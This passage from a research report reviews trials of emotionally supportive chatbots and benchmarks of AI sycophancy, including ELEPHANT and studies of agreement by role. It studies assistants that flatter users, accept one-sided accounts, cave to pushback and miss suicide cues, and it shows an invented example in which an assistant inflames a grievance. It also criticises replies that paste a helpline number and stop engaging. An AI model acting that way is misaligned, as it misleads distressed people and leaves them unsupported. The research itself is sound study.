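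Clients practise the same shift in concreteness training. They recall a recent upset and go through it slowly, as if watching a film, noticing what they saw and heard and the order in which things happened. They look for moments when things could have gone differently, then choose something to do. This is different from reliving the worst part. In the online chat experiment, recounting the upsetting details left people feeling worse than taking a broader view. An assistant should therefore ask about the order of events and what might come next, and avoid probing for how terrible it felt.

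The first trials of individual therapy were encouraging but small. In 2011, Watkins and colleagues reported a trial with 42 people who were still depressed despite medication. Among those who had up to 12 sessions of RFCBT as well as their usual care, 62% reached remission, compared with 21% of those who had usual care alone. The extra attention could account for some of that difference. In 2020, Morten Hvenegaard and colleagues reported a more demanding test, a Danish trial that assigned 131 outpatients to group RFCBT or ordinary group CBT. RFCBT had a modest advantage at the end of treatment, but the groups did not differ significantly six months later. RFCBT also did not reduce rumination significantly more than ordinary CBT, so it is unclear why its patients did better at the end of treatment.

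Concreteness training has had mixed results as a treatment by itself. In a 2012 trial with 121 depressed patients in primary care, Watkins and colleagues found that a guided self-help version reduced depression more than usual care did. It reduced rumination more than relaxation training did, but was not significantly better than relaxation training at reducing depression.

The online versions are more relevant to assistants. In a 2017 trial, Maurice Topper and colleagues assigned 251 adolescents and young adults who worried or ruminated a lot to a waiting list or to six weeks of training based on RFCBT, either in a group or online. Over the following year, about 15% of those in each version of the training had depression, compared with 32% of those on the waiting list. In 2019, Lorna Cook and colleagues tested an online version with 235 British university students. Students guided by a therapist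 were 34% less likely to become depressed over 15 months than students with usual care, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

Online RFCBT can therefore probably help some people who ruminate. But these programs were structured courses with exercises to practise between sessions, and in the main versions a therapist read the person's work and responded. Nobody has shown that one well-chosen "how" question from a chatbot has any lasting effect.

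### Choosing the next reply

The evidence supports a sequence of decisions that an assistant could make before each reply. The table applies this sequence to the missed birthday call. No trial has tested the whole sequence, and some steps have much better support than others.

| Decision | What the assistant might say |
|---|---|
| **Is anyone in danger?** | "When you say you can't go on, are you thinking about killing yourself?" |
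| **What does the person feel?** | "You were waiting for her to call, and it hurt when she didn't." |
| **Do they want to be heard or helped?** | "Would you like to talk about it, or think about what to do?" |
| **Is the conversation moving?** | Nothing extra if it is. The assistant keeps listening. |
| **If it is stuck, what one thing could help?** | "What happened the last time you two spoke?" |
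| **Does the person now feel unheard?** | "I moved on too quickly. It hurt, whatever her reason was." |

Danger, including suicide, violence from a partner and medical emergencies, comes first because a reflection or a clever reframing can delay urgent help. An assistant should check for it in every message, since people often mention it late. Someone who may have lost touch with reality also needs a different kind of response. In 2014, Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 studies and found no significant increase in suicidal thoughts after people were asked about suicide, though some developers worry that asking will put the idea in a person's head.

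If the person says yes, the assistant should ask whether they have a plan and the means to carry it out, and help them reach a crisis service or someone who can be with them. This step fails when the assistant responds to any dark phrase by pasting a helpline number and then stops engaging. A user who gets that response after writing "I could have died of embarrassment" may be less candid next time.

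When there is no immediate danger, the assistant can start with one sentence that reflects the person's feeling but not any accusation they made, since most people like some comfort first. Starting every reply this way becomes irritating, particularly if the person has asked a practical question.

Asking whether someone wants to be heard or helped reduces guesswork. Rimé and colleagues cite research in which listeners consistently assumed that people mainly wanted comfort. The question is unnecessary when the answer is already clear, as in "What should I text her?", and someone who is crying may find it overwhelming to have to choose. The assistant also shouldn't treat the answer as fixed for the rest of the conversation, since someone who first wanted to be heard may later welcome a different question.

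Some developers decide in advance when a chatbot should offer suggestions. *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda* describes a relationship chatbot that was prompted to reflect, validate and ask one question at a time for at least 20 interactions, and to save its suggestions until near the end. This protects people from hasty advice, but someone who wants help with a text message has to wait too long. A better test is whether the person's messages still contain anything new. If they do, the assistant can follow along without adding a technique.

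If nothing new has appeared for several turns, the assistant can try one of three additions. It should offer only one at a time, so that the person can respond to it.

| Addition | When it suits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A concrete detail:** "What happened the last time you two spoke?" | The person keeps asking "why", or "always" and "never" are replacing events | It turns into an interrogation, or sends the person back to the most painful moment |
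| **A wider view:** "How might someone who knows you both see this?" | The person has had time to talk, and the feeling has eased a little | It comes too early, sounds preachy or invents a kind motive for the sister |
| **A small step:** "Would it help to leave this until the morning?" | The person can do something about the problem, or is too tired to think about it | It sounds like a way of ending the conversation, or asks a grieving person to fix their grief |

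A concrete question is usually the safest start, because it works even if the person wants to be heard and doesn't require the assistant to know who is right. Offering a wider view has the strongest experimental support but needs more care. The assistant should phrase it as a question so the person can reject it, and should never use it to soften an accurate account of abuse.

The choice also depends on what the person can control. Shu et al. (2021) describe a long-standing proposal that practical support suits problems people can change, while emotional support suits those they can't. In another part of Nozaki and Mikolajczak's research, 360 Japanese adults wrote letters to two fictional pen pals, a woman whose dog had died and another who had lost her job. Raters thought empathy helped in both sets of letters, but more in those about the dog's death. So the person who puts out a second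 cup for a dead father may need company more than any of the three additions, while someone dreading a meeting tomorrow could benefit from a plan.

Sometimes the person reacts badly to the addition. They might write "So it's my fault?", or just "I guess", which is easier to miss. The assistant should then go back to the feeling and drop the suggestion for a while, but it shouldn't say that the person was right about the sister all along. If the assistant agrees after every objection, users will learn that they can get agreement by objecting, and the assistant will drop reasonable doubts just because someone disliked them.

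### One conversation in two versions

This invented eight-turn conversation illustrates the procedure. The first three turns are the same in both versions. The person writes, "My sister didn't call on my birthday. She has never cared about me." The assistant replies, "You were hoping she'd call, and it hurt when the day went by. Do you want to talk about it, or think about what to do?" The person answers, "Just talk. I had my phone next to me until midnight. I don't know why I bother. She's always been like this."

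The versions diverge at turn 4. In the first, the assistant writes, "You waited all evening and she couldn't even send a text. It's exhausting when someone is always like this." The person replies, "Exactly. She hardly spoke to me at Christmas either. What's wrong with me?" At turn 6, the assistant writes, "First Christmas, and now your birthday. It must be so painful to keep finding out that you don't matter to her." The person replies, "I don't matter to any of them. I don't think they'd notice if I wasn't here." The assistant ends with, "You feel invisible to your whole family, and that's such a lonely place to be. I'm here for as long as you need."

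In turn 4 of the second version, the assistant asks about a detail: "You kept the phone beside you until midnight. What were you hoping she'd say?" The person writes, "Just happy birthday. Last year she sang it down the phone, really badly. We've barely talked since we sold Mum's house." In turn 6 the assistant tries a wider view: "So last year she rang and sang to you. Could selling the house have something to do with this year?" The person replies, "Oh, so now I'm supposed to feel sorry for her?" The assistant returns to the feeling: "No. You waited until midnight and she didn't ring, and that hurt whatever the reason was. It sounds as if you miss her, too."

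In turn 4, the first assistant adopts the person's view that the sister is always like this, and in turn 6 it presents "you don't matter to her" as something the person has discovered. The assistant sounds warm throughout, and many users would rate it highly, even as the complaint grows from one missed call to a whole family. Its most serious mistake is in turn 8, where it responds to "I don't think they'd notice if I wasn't here" with sympathy. That remark could be about family gatherings or suicide, and the assistant should ask which.

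The second assistant also makes a mistake. It offers an explanation one turn too soon, and the person hears it as taking the sister's side. Still, the earlier question helped the person remember a birthday when the sister did call, and that memory is harder to dismiss than an assistant's reassurance. The person hasn't forgiven the sister or decided to call her, and there is no reason to expect either after eight turns. If they repeat "she has never cared" several more times without adding anything, the assistant could ask whether they would like to leave it until the morning.

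## What trials of supportive chatbots show

Researchers have tested chatbots on several thousand people who were angry, heartbroken, depressed or ambivalent about smoking. Most of these trials compared a chatbot with no chatbot, or one whole chatbot with another, so they show more about whether a conversation helped than about which replies made the difference. None of them compared an assistant that only reflects a person's distress with one that also offers another view, as the two versions of the conversation about the sister did.

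### Adding validation to reframing

Li and Shih came closest in *Managing Anger*. They asked employed American adults to write at least 80 words about a recent incident at work that made them angry, then discuss it with OpenAI's GPT-4o over at least five exchanges. The analysis covers 1,208 people.

The researchers always told the model to reframe the incident, for example by suggesting that an irritating colleague might have personal problems. For about half of the participants, they also told it to name the person's emotion in every reply and say that it accepted and shared the feeling. About half believed they were talking to Emily Carter, a human expert the researchers had invented.

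| What GPT-4o did | Whom people thought they were talking to | Average fall in anger (7-point scale) | How well people thought it worked (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reframing | An AI | 0.92 | 3.4 |
| Reframing and validation | An AI | 1.18 | 3.8 |
| Reframing | A human | 1.24 | 4.0 |
| Reframing and validation | A human | 1.49 | 4.3 |

Among people who knew they were talking to an AI, anger fell by 0.26 points more with validation than without it. This is a small effect, about 0.19 standard deviations. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had received validation would show the larger fall about 55% of the time. A broader measure of negative emotion fell by 0.39 points with validation and 0.31 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

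No group received validation alone, so the experiment can't show what happens when a chatbot comforts someone but leaves their interpretation unchanged, which is the main worry about mirroring. The experiment also had no group that skipped the chat, so some of the fall in anger may have come from time passing.

The validating version also combined validation with mirroring, as this report uses those terms. It was instructed to match the intensity of the person's feelings and use exclamation marks, and one of the model replies was "I can't help but feel a bit hurt as well." The small benefit could have come from either the validation or the mirroring, and it might have been larger without the mirroring.

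Li and Shih conclude that validation worked by making the chatbot seem more empathic, supportive and expert. But people rated these qualities in the same survey as their anger, so some may have rated the chatbot more highly because they had already calmed down.

Believing that the chatbot was human reduced anger by a further 0.3 points, slightly more than validation did. That figure may be too high, because the researchers removed 87 people who did not believe that Emily Carter was human. Those people may well have found the replies least helpful, and the researchers did not remove a comparable group from the AI conditions.

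Less anger isn't always a good result, either. Someone whose manager has taken credit for their work may have reason to stay angry, and Li and Shih cite research showing that anger can move people to confront unfair treatment. Li and Shih didn't check whether the reframings were plausible accounts of what had happened.

### Venting to a chatbot

Two experiments from Singapore examined a more open kind of conversation, in which people told a chatbot what was bothering them. In *AI as your ally* (Hu, Chua and colleagues, 2025), 150 university students vented about recent irritations in two sessions, a week apart and in random order. In one session they wrote in a Word document, and in the other they messaged My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, as if texting a friend. Each journaling session lasted ten minutes, according to *AI-assisted venting can boost psychological well-being, study suggests* (Dolan,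 2024).

Students felt less angry, frustrated and afraid after using the chatbot than after journaling, but they were no less lonely and felt no better supported. Sadness and stress did not differ significantly either, according to Singapore Management University, where the researchers work. A likely reason for the result on sadness, which Dolan mentions, is that the students mostly chose to write about things that had made them angry.

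Students in the comparison group wrote in a journal and got no replies, so the chatbot's benefit could have come from reflection, reframing, advice or the distraction of having someone to text. Writing alone about an irritation for ten minutes may also have kept some students annoyed, which would make almost any conversation look good by comparison.

In *Emotional support through AI*, Hu, Ho and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 279 people to vent to an AI or to what they believed was a human. An AI wrote the replies in both cases, with slight edits to make the supposed human convincing. Stress and loneliness fell, and people felt more supported, to a similar extent in both groups.

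This result may still be consistent with Emily Carter's advantage over the AI, which was only about 0.2 standard deviations. A comparison of two groups of 140 would miss an effect of that size about half the time. The loneliness result doesn't show that chatbots relieve loneliness, because everyone vented to someone or something, and the study can't separate the effect of the replies from the effect of telling the story.

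### Relief after a session and recovery weeks later

Li and Shih measured anger immediately after the conversation, and the students in the journaling experiment answered surveys at the end of each session. Results like these show relief, but not whether the person will be angry again by bedtime or spend the next evening telling the chatbot the same story.

The best evidence on later effects comes from *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 254 British and American adults who had been through a breakup either to one conversation of about 20 minutes with a chatbot called overit or to surveys alone. Overit ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

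Overit was designed to help users question their beliefs as well as to listen. It first asked about the breakup and how the person felt. In the second stage, it looked for a painful belief, such as "I'm not good enough", and asked what supported or contradicted it. It then used "what if" questions to suggest other explanations, and finally asked what had changed in the person's thinking. A separate call to the model checked the last three exchanges for progress, and the conversation couldn't move past the second stage until that check had found a belief to work on.

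| Time since the conversation | Fall in breakup distress with overit | Fall with surveys only | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 9.2 points | 3.7 points | 0.70 |
| About 1 month | 9.8 points | 7.3 points | 0.26 |

Average distress in both groups was about 35 or 36 points at the start. The difference after a week was large for a single conversation. A month later, people who had used overit had not relapsed, and the gap had narrowed because the other group was catching up. Menzel and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have sped up a recovery that would have happened anyway, which would still be worthwhile.

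Several features of the trial probably exaggerate the benefit. A third of participants did not complete the one-week survey, and people who disliked the chatbot may have been more likely to drop out. Only the overit group saw their distress converted into a "recovery score", which could have influenced their later answers. Although some participants had separated much more recently, the breakups were 18 months old on average, and nearly a third of participants had a new partner. A drop of 3.7 points in one week without any help therefore suggests that answering the same questions twice lowered people's scores.

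People in the overit group were more likely to report a sudden insight, and those who did improved more. One participant realised they had taken all the blame for a relationship when, in their words, "I was failed by someone I trusted". That might be an accurate and overdue correction or a new one-sided story that hurts less, and a distress scale can't distinguish the two. Endorsing the person's anger at their former partner could produce the same improvement.

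The other group had no conversation, so the trial can't show that challenging beliefs was what helped. Twenty minutes of reflection might have helped as much. Menzel and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend testing overit against a chatbot that reflects without challenging. Some users found overit's directness uncomfortable, so it would be useful to know whether that discomfort was necessary.

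The result also needs replicating because early gains from short online programmes often disappear. Menzel and colleagues cite a study of 12 single-session programmes for depression in which nearly all brought immediate improvement, but only two still had an effect four weeks later.

### Therapy chatbots compared with ChatGPT

If the method matters, a chatbot built around a therapy should do better than a general assistant. Two trials tested this over several weeks and had different results.

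Kuta (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 147 adults to ChatMind, ChatGPT or no chatbot for three weeks. ChatMind is based on solution-focused therapy, so it asks what the person wants and guides them towards a small step. Kuta told the ChatGPT group to talk about whatever was bothering them, as if to a therapy chatbot. Both chatbot groups were told to hold nine conversations.

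Depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell 2.7 points more with ChatMind, and 2.5 points more with ChatGPT, than with no chatbot. Both differences were statistically significant but smaller than 3.3 points, which Kuta gives as the smallest difference a patient would usually find meaningful. Neither chatbot group improved significantly on anxiety, wellbeing or a second depression questionnaire.

The two chatbots had similar results, but the trial was too small to show that they are equally good. Its results are compatible with an advantage of more than two points for either one. Only 39% of the ChatMind group finished all their sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group, perhaps partly because ChatMind was harder to access. At least a third of participants did not complete the final survey.

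ChatMind did little better than ChatGPT, even though only ChatMind had a therapeutic structure. Both may have helped through something they shared, such as a regular chance to put a problem into words. The two kinds of conversation may also have been more alike than they were described to be, if ChatGPT suggested next steps without special instructions.

In *Exploring the Effectiveness of a Psychological Counseling Domain-Specific Chatbot (Nancy)*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that runs on a language model specialised for psychological counselling. They randomly assigned 501 Mandarin-speaking adults with at least mild depression or anxiety to Nancy, ChatGPT, an e-book about mental health or a waiting list. After 28 days, depression scores in the Nancy group had fallen by 2.1 points more than in the ChatGPT group and 3.0 points more than in the waiting-list group. Anxiety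 had also fallen more.

Users rated Nancy and ChatGPT as almost equally empathic, at 35.5 and 34.9. If the difference in depression is real, people could not have identified the more helpful chatbot by how well it seemed to understand them. Ratings of supportiveness were also a poor guide to what helped in Batenburg and Das's experiment.

Nancy beat the e-book by 5.8 points but the waiting list by only 3.0, which implies that reading the e-book was nearly three points worse than doing nothing. A self-help book is unlikely to make people that much more depressed. Something else, such as disappointment or uneven dropout, may have affected the e-book group and could have affected the other comparisons too. By the same subtraction, ChatGPT beat the waiting list by less than one point, much less than in Kuta's trial.

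Other trials, which did not use a general assistant as a comparison, have found larger benefits from therapy chatbots. The best known is a 2025 trial of Therabot, a generative chatbot from Dartmouth College. Therabot substantially reduced depression over four weeks compared with a waiting list. This result is encouraging for people who would otherwise have no help, but it doesn't show how much reflection contributed.

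### Do better reflections lead to better results?

A few studies changed or measured the reflections themselves. Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave 160 adults one of two versions of Woebot, a self-help chatbot, for two weeks. One version followed scripted rules, and the other used a language model to write some of its replies. When a user described a problem, Woebot restated it and asked whether the restatement was right.

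Users confirmed 98% of these summaries from the generative version and 69% from the scripted one. Many of the summaries were simple. For example, when one user said their day had been stressful and they were depressed, Woebot replied that the stress had left them feeling down, and the user typed "pretty much".

Despite the large difference in accuracy, both groups rated their bond with Woebot 3.9 on average at the end and were about equally satisfied. Perhaps a wrong guess does little harm when the chatbot asks for a correction. But the trial was too small to rule out modest differences, and it didn't measure symptoms, so it doesn't show whether the more accurate version helped people more. Woebot's maker ran and paid for the trial.

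A friendly addition can also go wrong. The generative version of Woebot made its worst guess when a user wrote only that they were hungover. It responded that this can mean having had a good time and making memories. Someone worried about their drinking would have taken this as a reason to keep drinking.

Researchers have studied reflections in more detail with smokers, using motivational interviewing (MI). *A Motivational Interviewing Chatbot With Generative Reflections* (Brown, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) tested four versions of the chatbot MIBot on 349 smokers who had little confidence that they could quit. The chatbot asked five questions, starting with what they liked most and least about smoking. One version answered every reply with "Thank you". The others used GPT-2, a much weaker model than today's, to write a reflection.

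*A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (Ali, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that ran on GPT-4o and held free-form conversations, typically about 19 minutes long. The table shows how much smokers' ratings, on scales from 0 to 10, had risen a week after each kind of conversation.

| How MIBot responded | Smokers | Confidence that they could quit | Importance of quitting |
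|---|---|---|---|
| "Thank you" | 52 | +1.0 | +0.3 |
| Early GPT-2 reflections | 98 | +1.2 | +0.4 |
| Improved GPT-2 reflections | 99 | +1.3 | +0.3 |
| Improved GPT-2 reflections and more questions | 100 | +1.3 | +0.7 |
| Free conversation with GPT-4o | 106 | +1.7 | +0.5 |

Confidence rose by one point even when the chatbot replied with a scripted "Thank you" instead of a reflection, and the GPT-2 reflections added at most 0.3. The questions may have caused most of this gain by getting people to think about a habit they usually ignore. The researchers had also selected people with low confidence, whose ratings would tend to rise somewhat on a second measurement even without a chatbot.

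These comparisons are weak because the researchers tested the versions one after another on different groups of recruits, without randomising. The GPT-4o group also started with less confidence, which left more room to improve. The only version of MIBot with GPT-2 reflections that showed a clear rise in importance also asked extra questions.

Smokers' behaviour changed even less. Brown and colleagues found no significant increase in quit attempts in the week after any of the reflecting versions. After the conversation, 71% of the "Thank you" group said they had cut down in some way, compared with 68% to 74% in the groups that received reflections.

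Poor reflections could explain some of this. By a strict standard, only 55% of the improved GPT-2 system's reflections were consistent with MI before a filter removed some of the bad ones. The most common error, and one of the worst a reflection can make in MI, was to reverse the person's meaning. For example, someone who wanted to quit might be told that they wanted to keep smoking.

Newer models are much better at writing reflections. In *Generation of Backward-Looking Complex Reflections for a Motivational Interviewing–Based Smoking Cessation Chatbot*, Kumar, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 connect a smoker's latest answer to an earlier one. For example, when someone who disliked having bad breath said they wanted to smoke less, GPT-4 wrote that cutting down might help with the bad breath. Raters accepted 88% of 150 such reflections, but GPT-4 wrote them for old transcripts, so no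 smoker responded to them.

In the GPT-4o conversations, an automated assessment rated 98% of MIBot's statements as consistent with MI, compared with 92% in a collection of good human counselling. Excluding neutral remarks, 59% of what smokers said was change talk. Ali and colleagues call the change talk result perhaps the most important sign that MIBot works. It is weaker evidence than they suggest, because the amount of change talk in human MI sessions has not reliably predicted whether people change.

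A fluent reflection can also favour continued smoking. In *Can chatbots help to motivate smoking cessation?*, a motivational interviewing chatbot told people who smoked within five minutes of waking, "You feel that cigarettes help you to start your day." The chatbot supplied a reason to continue, though they had said only when they smoked, not why. The same researchers' later chatbot, described in *Effectiveness and User Experience of a Smoking Cessation Chatbot*, did better with someone worried about stained teeth by reflecting their wish to look and smell good.

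Brown and colleagues report that the earlier of these two studies, with 153 participants, found no significant difference between the MI chatbot and one that did not use MI. Motivation to quit rose with both. Together with the near-zero correlation between therapists' use of reflections and their clients' outcomes, these results give little reason to expect that adding reflections will make an assistant more effective. They don't rule out a benefit from choosing reflections more carefully, which none of the studies tested separately.

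### Rumination and heavy use

Very few trials have measured rumination, although it is the most obvious way a sympathetic assistant could do harm. Hennemann, Fähnrich and colleagues (2025) measured it as a secondary outcome in *Generative AI versus human conversational agent for reducing procrastination*. They gave 62 students three text sessions with either ChatGPT or a human to help them stop procrastinating, and followed up six months later. No group went without sessions, so the trial could not show whether talking to a chatbot makes people ruminate more or less than they otherwise would.

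The change in procrastination did not differ significantly between the two groups. More worryingly, 43% of students reported unwanted effects, with no significant difference between ChatGPT and the human. Developers can't assume that a short, well-intended programme is harmless just because most users like it. But since the human sessions had similar effects, the problem may lie in the programme or in how the survey asked about side effects.

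Short trials are also poorly suited to studying the behaviour that causes most concern, returning to the same problem night after night. The largest early study of daily use came from researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in 2025. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to text or voice and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

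People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the trial. The researchers assigned the kind of conversation but not the amount, so this doesn't show that heavy use caused the loneliness. Lonely people may have had more time for ChatGPT and more reason to talk to it. The differences between the assigned groups are better evidence of cause. Being assigned personal topics led to slightly more loneliness but less emotional dependence than being assigned open-ended conversation.

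That mixed result is a reason not to simply steer users away from personal subjects. It also doesn't settle the main question, because a personal conversation can mix reflection, advice and agreement in any proportion. To detect co-rumination, a trial would need to record what the assistant said, whether the person kept returning to the same complaint, and how much they ruminated when they weren't using it.

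### Is it only "structured mirroring"?

In *Perceived Support Is Not Psychological Change*, Mahat-Shamir, Payes and Kagan (2026) argue that researchers have confused feeling supported, having fewer symptoms for a while, and lasting change in how people understand themselves and relate to others. A person can have the first two without the third. They think chatbots mainly provide the first two, through what they call structured mirroring, so even a trial with good results may not satisfy critics who share their view.

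Mahat-Shamir and colleagues give the example of someone overwhelmed by their mother's decline. The chatbot says how painful that sounds, then suggests that the person is both concerned for her and afraid of what her decline means for them. It asks which part they would like to explore. The person may leave calmer and with a more coherent account, but Mahat-Shamir and colleagues believe it is still the person's own account, only better organized.

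In their view, deeper change depends on meeting another mind. They borrow the Russian philosopher Mikhail Bakhtin's idea of a "surplus of seeing", meaning that others can see things about us that we can't see from where we stand. A therapist can misunderstand a client, disagree with them and repair the relationship afterwards. A chatbot has no standpoint of its own, so it can only work with the user's words and its training data.

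The trials support part of this argument. Nancy and ChatGPT seemed equally empathic but differed in their effect on depression, and Woebot's users felt no closer to the version that interpreted their messages more accurately. Feeling supported is evidently a poor measure of a chatbot's accuracy or its effect on depression. The immediate relief in the venting experiments is also consistent with a chatbot that calms people without changing much.

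The breakup trial is harder to reconcile with that view. Overit looked for a belief, questioned it and suggested explanations the person had not considered. One participant wrote that it "gave me insights that I just couldn't see myself", which is very close to what Bakhtin described. A chatbot, like a book, can evidently offer a useful outside view without having a mind.

Part of the disagreement comes from how broadly Mahat-Shamir and colleagues use the word "mirroring". They include reframing, and even the reply in their own example mentions a fear of what the decline meant for the person, which the person hadn't expressed. That makes the reply a complex reflection, and it could start the person thinking about something new. If every such addition counts as mirroring, the term can't be used to distinguish a chatbot that keeps someone stuck from one that helps them move on.

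Their stronger claim, about lasting change in how people see themselves and others, has not been tested. A lower distress score after a month doesn't show such a change, and four weeks is too short to see whether someone chooses a different sort of partner or stops expecting to be abandoned. But many human therapies aim only to reduce symptoms, as Mahat-Shamir and colleagues acknowledge, and a person who can sleep again after a breakup has benefited, even if their personality hasn't changed.

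They also accept that relief may lead to deeper change when it helps someone reflect or seek help. That seems plausible for someone who calms down enough to call their sister. But the same relief could have the opposite effect on someone who feels well enough after each chat to put off the call. To tell these two people apart, researchers would have to ask them weeks later whether they had spoken to their sister.

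## How comfort turns into agreement in current assistants

Current assistants comfort almost everyone who is in distress. They agree with people's accounts less often, but agreement becomes more common when the user is venting or keeps insisting, or when a prompt tells the assistant to act as a friend. Researchers know far less about how these people are doing a few weeks later than about what assistants say to them.

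### Replies from a "friend" and a "therapist"

Most of the 8,930 replies that Chi and colleagues collected from GPT-5.6 Luna offered some comfort. Each of the three behaviours in their Soothe group appeared in at least 80% of replies, and each Reframe behaviour appeared in at least 68%. The three Endorse behaviours were almost unrelated to the other two groups and appeared in 19% to 40% of replies.

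The model answered each post in three ways: without instructions, as a close friend, and as a therapist. The table shows, in standard deviations, how each role changed the replies compared with no instructions.

| Role | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Licensed therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

Both the friend and therapist roles made the assistant's replies more comforting. But it agreed more and offered fewer other interpretations as a friend, and did the opposite as a therapist. These shifts are small. The assistant was 13 percentage points more likely as a friend than as a therapist to state something uncertain as fact, such as another person's motives, and 7 points more likely to share the user's moral judgement.

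However, about 19% of all replies raised the emotional intensity, with no reliable difference between the friend role and the rest. The rubric also counts hedged agreement, so "It really does look like they weren't prioritizing your needs there" scores as mild endorsement because it tentatively supports a guess about someone's motives. The person whose sister didn't call could easily take this as simple kindness.

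People who vented received more agreement than people who asked for advice, by 0.31 standard deviations. The gap was still 0.23 after Chi and colleagues adjusted for the posts' topic, length, negativity and level of conflict. Wording may explain part of the gap, since a claim like "She has never cared" gives an assistant more to agree with than a question like "Am I reading too much into this?" When the researchers compared posts by the same users in both kinds of forum, they found more all-or-nothing language in venting and more tentative language in advice-seeking.

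The difference between the friend and therapist roles was also larger for venting. Users who state their interpretation most firmly may therefore get the most agreement, especially from an assistant playing a friend.

The researchers found effects in the same directions in an earlier test with GPT-5.3 and differently worded prompts, but GPT-5.3 is another OpenAI model. They studied only first replies and did not measure how anyone felt after reading them, so the results can't show that the extra agreement did harm.

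### Agreement that readers miss

Chi and colleagues tested whether people notice when a reply takes their side. They had 94 American adults each read one post and its three replies, rate how helpful the replies were and look for the same nine behaviours. Two clinically trained raters from a university counselling programme separately scored 60 of the 90 replies.

Both experts saw an endorsing behaviour in 30 instances. By majority vote, the lay raters identified 18 of these, or 60% (95% confidence interval 42% to 75%), compared with 86% of the comforting behaviours. They rarely reported endorsement where both experts saw none, so their main error was overlooking it.

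They also rated the replies as about equally helpful, at 2.87 out of 4 for the friend, 2.78 for the therapist and 2.73 for the model without instructions. Preference training often uses such ratings, and a developer who relied on these would have no reason to choose the version that agrees less.

The experts also had trouble identifying endorsement. Their agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.80 for Soothe and 0.69 for Reframe, but only 0.40 for Endorse. With so few replies, the true figure for Endorse could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64. One counsellor might find "That was unfair" presumptuous, while another might consider it ordinary decency. The lay raters missed 12 of the 30 instances that both experts identified, even though those are probably the clearer ones.

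These raters were reading replies to strangers. Someone who is hurt and wants to be believed may find it even harder to notice the agreement, but the study didn't test that.

### Social sycophancy and the ELEPHANT benchmark

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, study a broader tendency they call social sycophancy, which they define as protecting the user's "face" too much. Face is the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the image of themselves that people want others to accept. An assistant can protect it by praising or agreeing with the user, or by leaving out a criticism or not questioning an assumption.

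In 2025, Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models with ELEPHANT, a benchmark that scores replies to a fixed set of messages. On about 3,000 ordinary requests for advice, the models validated the user 72% of the time, compared with 22% for people who had answered the same requests. The models also accepted the user's framing of the problem 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people.

Another part of the benchmark uses Reddit's "Am I the Asshole" forum, where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. The researchers had GPT-4o retell stories in which readers had sided with the writer, using the other person's point of view. A model then judged both versions separately. On average, the models judged both people not to be in the wrong in 48% of the pairs.

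The newest ELEPHANT scores come from Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*. In April and May 2026 they sent the same messages to four models through the public app and through the API, which developers use to reach a model without the app. The first three rows cover 1,000 posts where Reddit readers had judged the writer to be at fault, and the last row covers 1,000 pairs of stories. Each cell gives the app's figure first and the API's second.

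| Share of replies or pairs | ChatGPT-5.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Validation:** affirms the user's feelings or perspective | 96%, 96% | 93%, 82% | 89%, 74% | 90%, 89% |
| **Indirectness:** softens criticism or guidance | 92%, 75% | 64%, 33% | 61%, 39% | 46%, 40% |
| **Framing:** accepts the user's account of the situation | 93%, 63% | 60%, 45% | 59%, 63% | 63%, 62% |
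| **Moral sycophancy:** tells both sides they did nothing wrong | 45%, 20% | 38%, 22% | 21%, 11% | 43%, 82% |

Users of the three American companies' apps generally got more sycophantic replies than developers did. The apps may include instructions to be warm and supportive, but Klem and Peters couldn't see the apps' instructions, so they couldn't confirm that this was the cause.

DeepSeek's app was much more consistent than its API in moral conflicts. Different instructions in the app seem a likelier reason than the importance of social harmony in Chinese culture, which Klem and Peters suggest may partly explain the result. Culture doesn't explain why two versions of one model from one company differ so much.

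The first three rows probably overstate the problem, because GPT-4o scored those replies and its scores matched human ratings poorly. In a sample where two human raters agreed with each other about framing, they found that 30% of replies accepted the user's framing, while GPT-4o put the figure at 52%. Cheng and colleagues had found much better agreement between GPT-4o and people on their own set of replies. The last row doesn't depend on a judge, but the models could answer only that the writer was or wasn't in the wrong, so a model that would fault neither side would count as sycophantic.

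ELEPHANT also treats validation as a form of sycophancy, so its overall scores are a poor way to tell comfort from agreement. It counts "It makes sense that you're upset" against a model, just as it does accepting a false accusation. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that validation and indirectness are sometimes appropriate. The scores for framing and moral sycophancy come closest to measuring endorsement.

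Accepting the user's framing was the hardest behavior to change. When Cheng and colleagues told models to be less sycophantic where appropriate, the models tended to apply the instruction to nearly every reply or to almost none. Rewriting a user's message in the third person helped somewhat, but the models still accepted most of the framing.

Researchers disagree about what the word "sycophancy" should cover. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, surveyed 106 experts, and 94% called sycophancy a significant problem. Most considered flattery sycophantic, but they were divided over softened feedback and a deferential tone. A model's ranking can reverse depending on which behaviour a benchmark tests. Gemini was the least sycophantic model on ELEPHANT and the most sycophantic on SycEval, which tests whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user disputes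 it.

Comfort and agreement may also affect people differently. Ye and colleagues describe an experiment by Steve Rathje and others that separated validating language from one-sided information. Validation mainly made people enjoy the chatbot more, while the one-sided information made their attitudes more extreme.

### What happens when the user pushes back

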